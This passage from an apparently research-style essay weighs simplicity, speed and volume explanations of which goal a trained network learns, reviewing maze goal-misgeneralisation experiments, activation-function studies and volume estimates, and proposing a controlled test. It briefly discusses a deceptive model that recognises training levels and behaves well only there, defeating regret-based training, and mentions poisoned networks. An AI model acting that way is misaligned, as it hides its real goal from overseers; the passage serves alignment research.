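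Defenders still hope to make such claims. Hoogland's talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (2025) presents the theory as a way to understand and predict how AI systems generalise. To predict a goal, researchers would have to estimate each candidate's coefficient before training and say how much data they expect the candidate with the lower coefficient to need before it wins. According to *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, the theory's errors with finite data could be very large in networks with many weights. A defender who blamed every failed prediction on too little data would be protecting the theory from refutation.

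### Measuring a bias by the evidence that overcomes it

Measuring the strength of a bias is one way to limit the freedom in these arguments. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built mazes in which they could control how much of the training data separated two goals. In one maze, a mouse earned a reward for reaching cheese. The cheese was on a dish in most training levels, so "go to the cheese" and "go to the dish" led to the same behaviour. The cheese and the dish were apart in the remaining levels, whose share the researchers varied from 0.001% to 10%. They tested every agent on levels where the two were apart.

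With ordinary training, which draws levels from a fixed distribution, agents learned to go to the cheese if at least about 1% of levels separated the goals. They needed about 10% in the maze where the cheese was usually in the corner and in the maze with keys and chests. A few separating levels are therefore not always enough, although 2% was enough in CoinRun.

The threshold could serve as a measure of bias. If the bias towards the dish is worth $B$ nats and each separating level provides $e$ nats of evidence against it, the two balance after $n$ levels when the share of separating levels is

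$$\alpha^* = \frac{B}{n e}$$

Nobody knows $n$ or $e$ for an SGD-trained network, but they cancel out in a comparison between similar experiments. If a change to the network raised the threshold from 0.2% to 1%, the bias would be five times as strong.

The formula also predicts that training on more levels lowers the threshold in proportion. Abdel Sadek and colleagues normally trained for 200 million steps, but continued some ordinary runs to 1.5 billion. If the bias is fixed, the threshold should fall from 1% to about 0.13% in these longer runs. During the extra training, agents at a share of 0.1% gradually stopped going for the dish, while agents at lower shares improved much less. This roughly fits the prediction, but each result is an average of only three runs.

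The thresholds could also arise because training stops short of the best possible return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if training stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average return, on a scale from 0 to 1, and at most a share $\varepsilon$ of levels separate the goals, an agent that pursues the wrong goal can be among the acceptable results. Even if it fails every separating level, it loses at most $\varepsilon$ in average return. The researchers say their theory covers whether the wrong goal is possible and does not model inductive bias. Longer training would reduce $\varepsilon$ and so lower the threshold even without inductive bias.

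A further experiment helps separate the two explanations because it changed the bias directly. The agents see the maze as a stack of grids, called channels, each marking the positions of one kind of thing. One channel showed the cheese and six identical ones showed the dish. Apart from this repetition, the two goals were symmetrical. When only one channel showed the dish, agents learned fairly well to go to the cheese even with few separating levels. Extra channels made ordinary training much more likely to produce agents that went to the dish. An explanation based on $\varepsilon$ alone doesn't predict this unless the channels also changed how close training came to the best return.

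The speed argument predicts no effect, since a network reads six channels in parallel. A simplicity argument also predicts none if its language describes the maze, because the word "dish" is as long as before. The volume argument does predict one. If the weights from the six channels each vary by $\sigma$ in a random network, their sum varies by $\sqrt6\,\sigma$, or about 2.4 times as much, so random networks typically respond more strongly to the dish.

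A defender of simplicity could adopt a language in which things that appear in more channels have shorter names. This would be a refinement if, for example, it correctly predicted the effect of giving the cheese six channels as well. The result is not conclusive evidence for volume either, because training adjusts all six dish weights at once, so the network learns to respond to the dish faster. Dividing the learning rate of those six weights by six would remove most of that advantage without changing the volume. If agents still favoured the dish, that would be stronger evidence for the volume argument.

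The study's main purpose was to find a training method that avoids the wrong goal. Its regret-based methods find levels where the agent's return falls furthest short of the best possible, and train on them more often. An agent that ignores the cheese does badly whenever the dish is away from the cheese, so the methods repeat such levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that an agent within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable worst-case shortfall is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on any mix of the available levels. If this training fully succeeds, no bias can preserve a goal that leads to low returns on some of those levels.

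In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods produced agents that sought the cheese when 1% of levels separated the goals. The most advanced method, which was given the best possible return and could make edited copies of useful levels, worked in all three mazes at every nonzero share of such levels tested. When it had to estimate the best return, it did worse than ordinary training in the maze with keys and chests. The number of dish channels hardly affected how much the methods increased the share of levels that separated the goals, so an experimenter can vary the evidence and the bias independently.

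The proof assumes that developers can train on separating levels and reward the right behaviour there. A deceptive model that recognised those levels as training would behave correctly on them, so these methods would find no shortfall.

### Changing the preference for simple functions

Another way to change the bias is to change the activation function, which determines how each unit in a network responds to its input. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, replaced the usual ReLU with curves made of about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trained a network with a fixed curve, and an outer loop changed the curve to improve the network's results on separate validation data. To measure the trained network's complexity, they moved in small steps from one training example to another and added up the sizes of the changes in its output. Outputs of 0,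 0, 1, 1 give a total of 1, while outputs of 0, 1, 0, 1 give 3.

In the experiment closest to a choice between goals, every image combined a handwritten digit with a small photograph. Both halves predicted the correct label in training, so a network could rely on either. ReLU networks relied on the digits and did no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. Teney and colleagues then found one activation function that shifted networks towards the photographs and another that shifted them towards the digits. Because the training images were the same, the networks' bias must have changed.

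The outer loop selected each curve using validation images in which only the desired half was informative. The researchers therefore fitted the bias to the result they wanted, so their result does not show that anyone could have predicted the choice. With enough training, the networks also went back to relying mainly on the simpler features. Teney and colleagues say that predicting before training whether a network suits a dataset is an open problem, and that solving it would be extremely useful.

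A bias fitted in one setting can carry over to another, at least among related tasks. A single curve learned from 22 arithmetic and algebraic tasks together averaged 61.5% accuracy across them, compared with 19.9% for ReLU. Many curves learned for one of these tasks also helped with others.

The experiments do not separate simplicity from volume. When Teney and colleagues randomly changed the weights of a network whose activation functions favoured complex functions, the resulting networks were also unusually complex. They conclude that complex functions had become more abundant in that part of parameter space. As with the starting weights of tanh networks, description length in a fixed language cannot explain the change by itself. A simplicity argument needs an extra parameter for how strongly each kind of network favours short descriptions, and its defenders would have to measure that parameter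 before using it. The bias also involved more than complexity, since networks with equally complex functions but different activation functions differed in accuracy on photographs of house numbers.

### A test with one intervention held back

A fair test needs a task whose solutions differ in description length, run time and volume. Suppose a maze contains eight kinds of object, only one of which earns a reward in each level. The colour of the walls shows which one, and so does a coded sign. An agent could store a list that pairs every colour with an object, which is a small version of a direct goal, or learn to decode the sign, which is a small version of a pointer goal. Both rules earn full reward in training, but in test levels the colour and the sign indicate different objects.

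The experimenters could then vary four things independently:

- **The number of wall colours.** Each colour adds three bits to the list, so 4 colours take 12 bits and 16 take 48, while the sign rule stays the same length.
- **The code on the sign.** Decoding it could take one look-up or a chain of four, which adds serial steps to the sign rule only.
- **The number of channels that show the sign.** Going from one to six should give the sign rule more volume.
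- **The activation function.** The alternative to ReLU should come from an unrelated task, so that nobody has fitted it to this one.

Some of these changes will affect more than one quantity, so the experimenters have to measure all three for both rules before they train any agent on the ambiguous levels. For simplicity, they would publish a language and write both rules in it. For run time, they would train networks on levels that fit only one rule and find the fewest layers a network needs to learn it. For volume, they would fix the distribution of weights, the tolerance and the set of test levels in advance, then estimate the volume around networks that had learned each rule. They would also state how often an agent must follow a rule to count as having learned it.

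Two versions of each of the four interventions make 16 combinations, so 100 random starts for each would mean 1,600 runs. Abdel Sadek and colleagues needed about 40 minutes on one processor for an ordinary run in their simpler mazes. At that rate, training the agents would take about 1,070 processor-hours, less than the 1,200 hours that their main experiments took. With 100 runs per combination, the standard error of each percentage is at most five points, so 80% would be easy to tell from 50%. If every agent learned the same rule, the experimenters could add levels on which the colour and the sign disagree until some agents learned the other rule, and measure the bias by the share of such levels needed.

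The activation function is the best intervention to hold back for testing. The experimenters would fit the exchange rate and the weight on each argument's quantity using the eight combinations with ReLU, then keep those values fixed to predict results for the other eight. Changing the activation function doesn't change the written rules or the number of look-ups, so the speed and fixed-language simplicity arguments predict the same percentages as before. The volume argument predicts a shift that depends on the volumes already measured. Holding back random runs from every combination would be a much weaker test, because a flexible model could pass just by interpolating.

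The predictions should be probabilities, so that the experimenters can compare the arguments by likelihood ratios like the 3.2 to 1 above. The experimenters should also test a hypothesis that uses none of the three quantities and predicts only that agents will learn whichever rule networks learn faster when each rule is taught separately. If this hypothesis predicted the results best, the order of learning would matter more than any of the proposed priors.

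### What is hard to measure in large models

Much of this would be impossible with a large language model. Developers can't train such a model hundreds of times to see how often each goal appears. A compression method gives only an upper limit on a description length, and the difference between two upper limits could have the opposite sign from the difference between the true lengths. Developers can limit a model's run time more easily than they can attribute it to a particular goal, because the model may use the same layers for deceptive reasoning and for its task.

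Volume estimates have a similar problem, since they are in effect lower bounds. Scherlis and Belrose say it is still unclear how close theirs are to the true values, even though their largest network had only 31 million weights. A network with 4,810 weights was small enough for them to use the full curvature of the behaviour around the trained weights. This should have helped them find the flattest directions, but to their surprise the result was hardly better than the simple estimate. With a very strict tolerance, the estimated volume of a poisoned network suddenly collapsed, but only because the computer's arithmetic was not precise enough. Anyone comparing two goals by volume would have to rule out such errors before treating a difference as real.

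One proposal is to measure the volume of starting points from which training leads to a given behaviour. This volume would almost exactly equal the probability that SGD produces the behaviour, so it would predict the results of training very well. It would not by itself support the volume argument, because it already includes everything that training does. It would be useful as a standard for checking the volume around the finished weights.

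Even with perfect estimates, researchers would need suitable models to compare. A model they deliberately made deceptive may store its goal differently from one that became deceptive in ordinary training, and the two models' volumes could differ for that reason alone.
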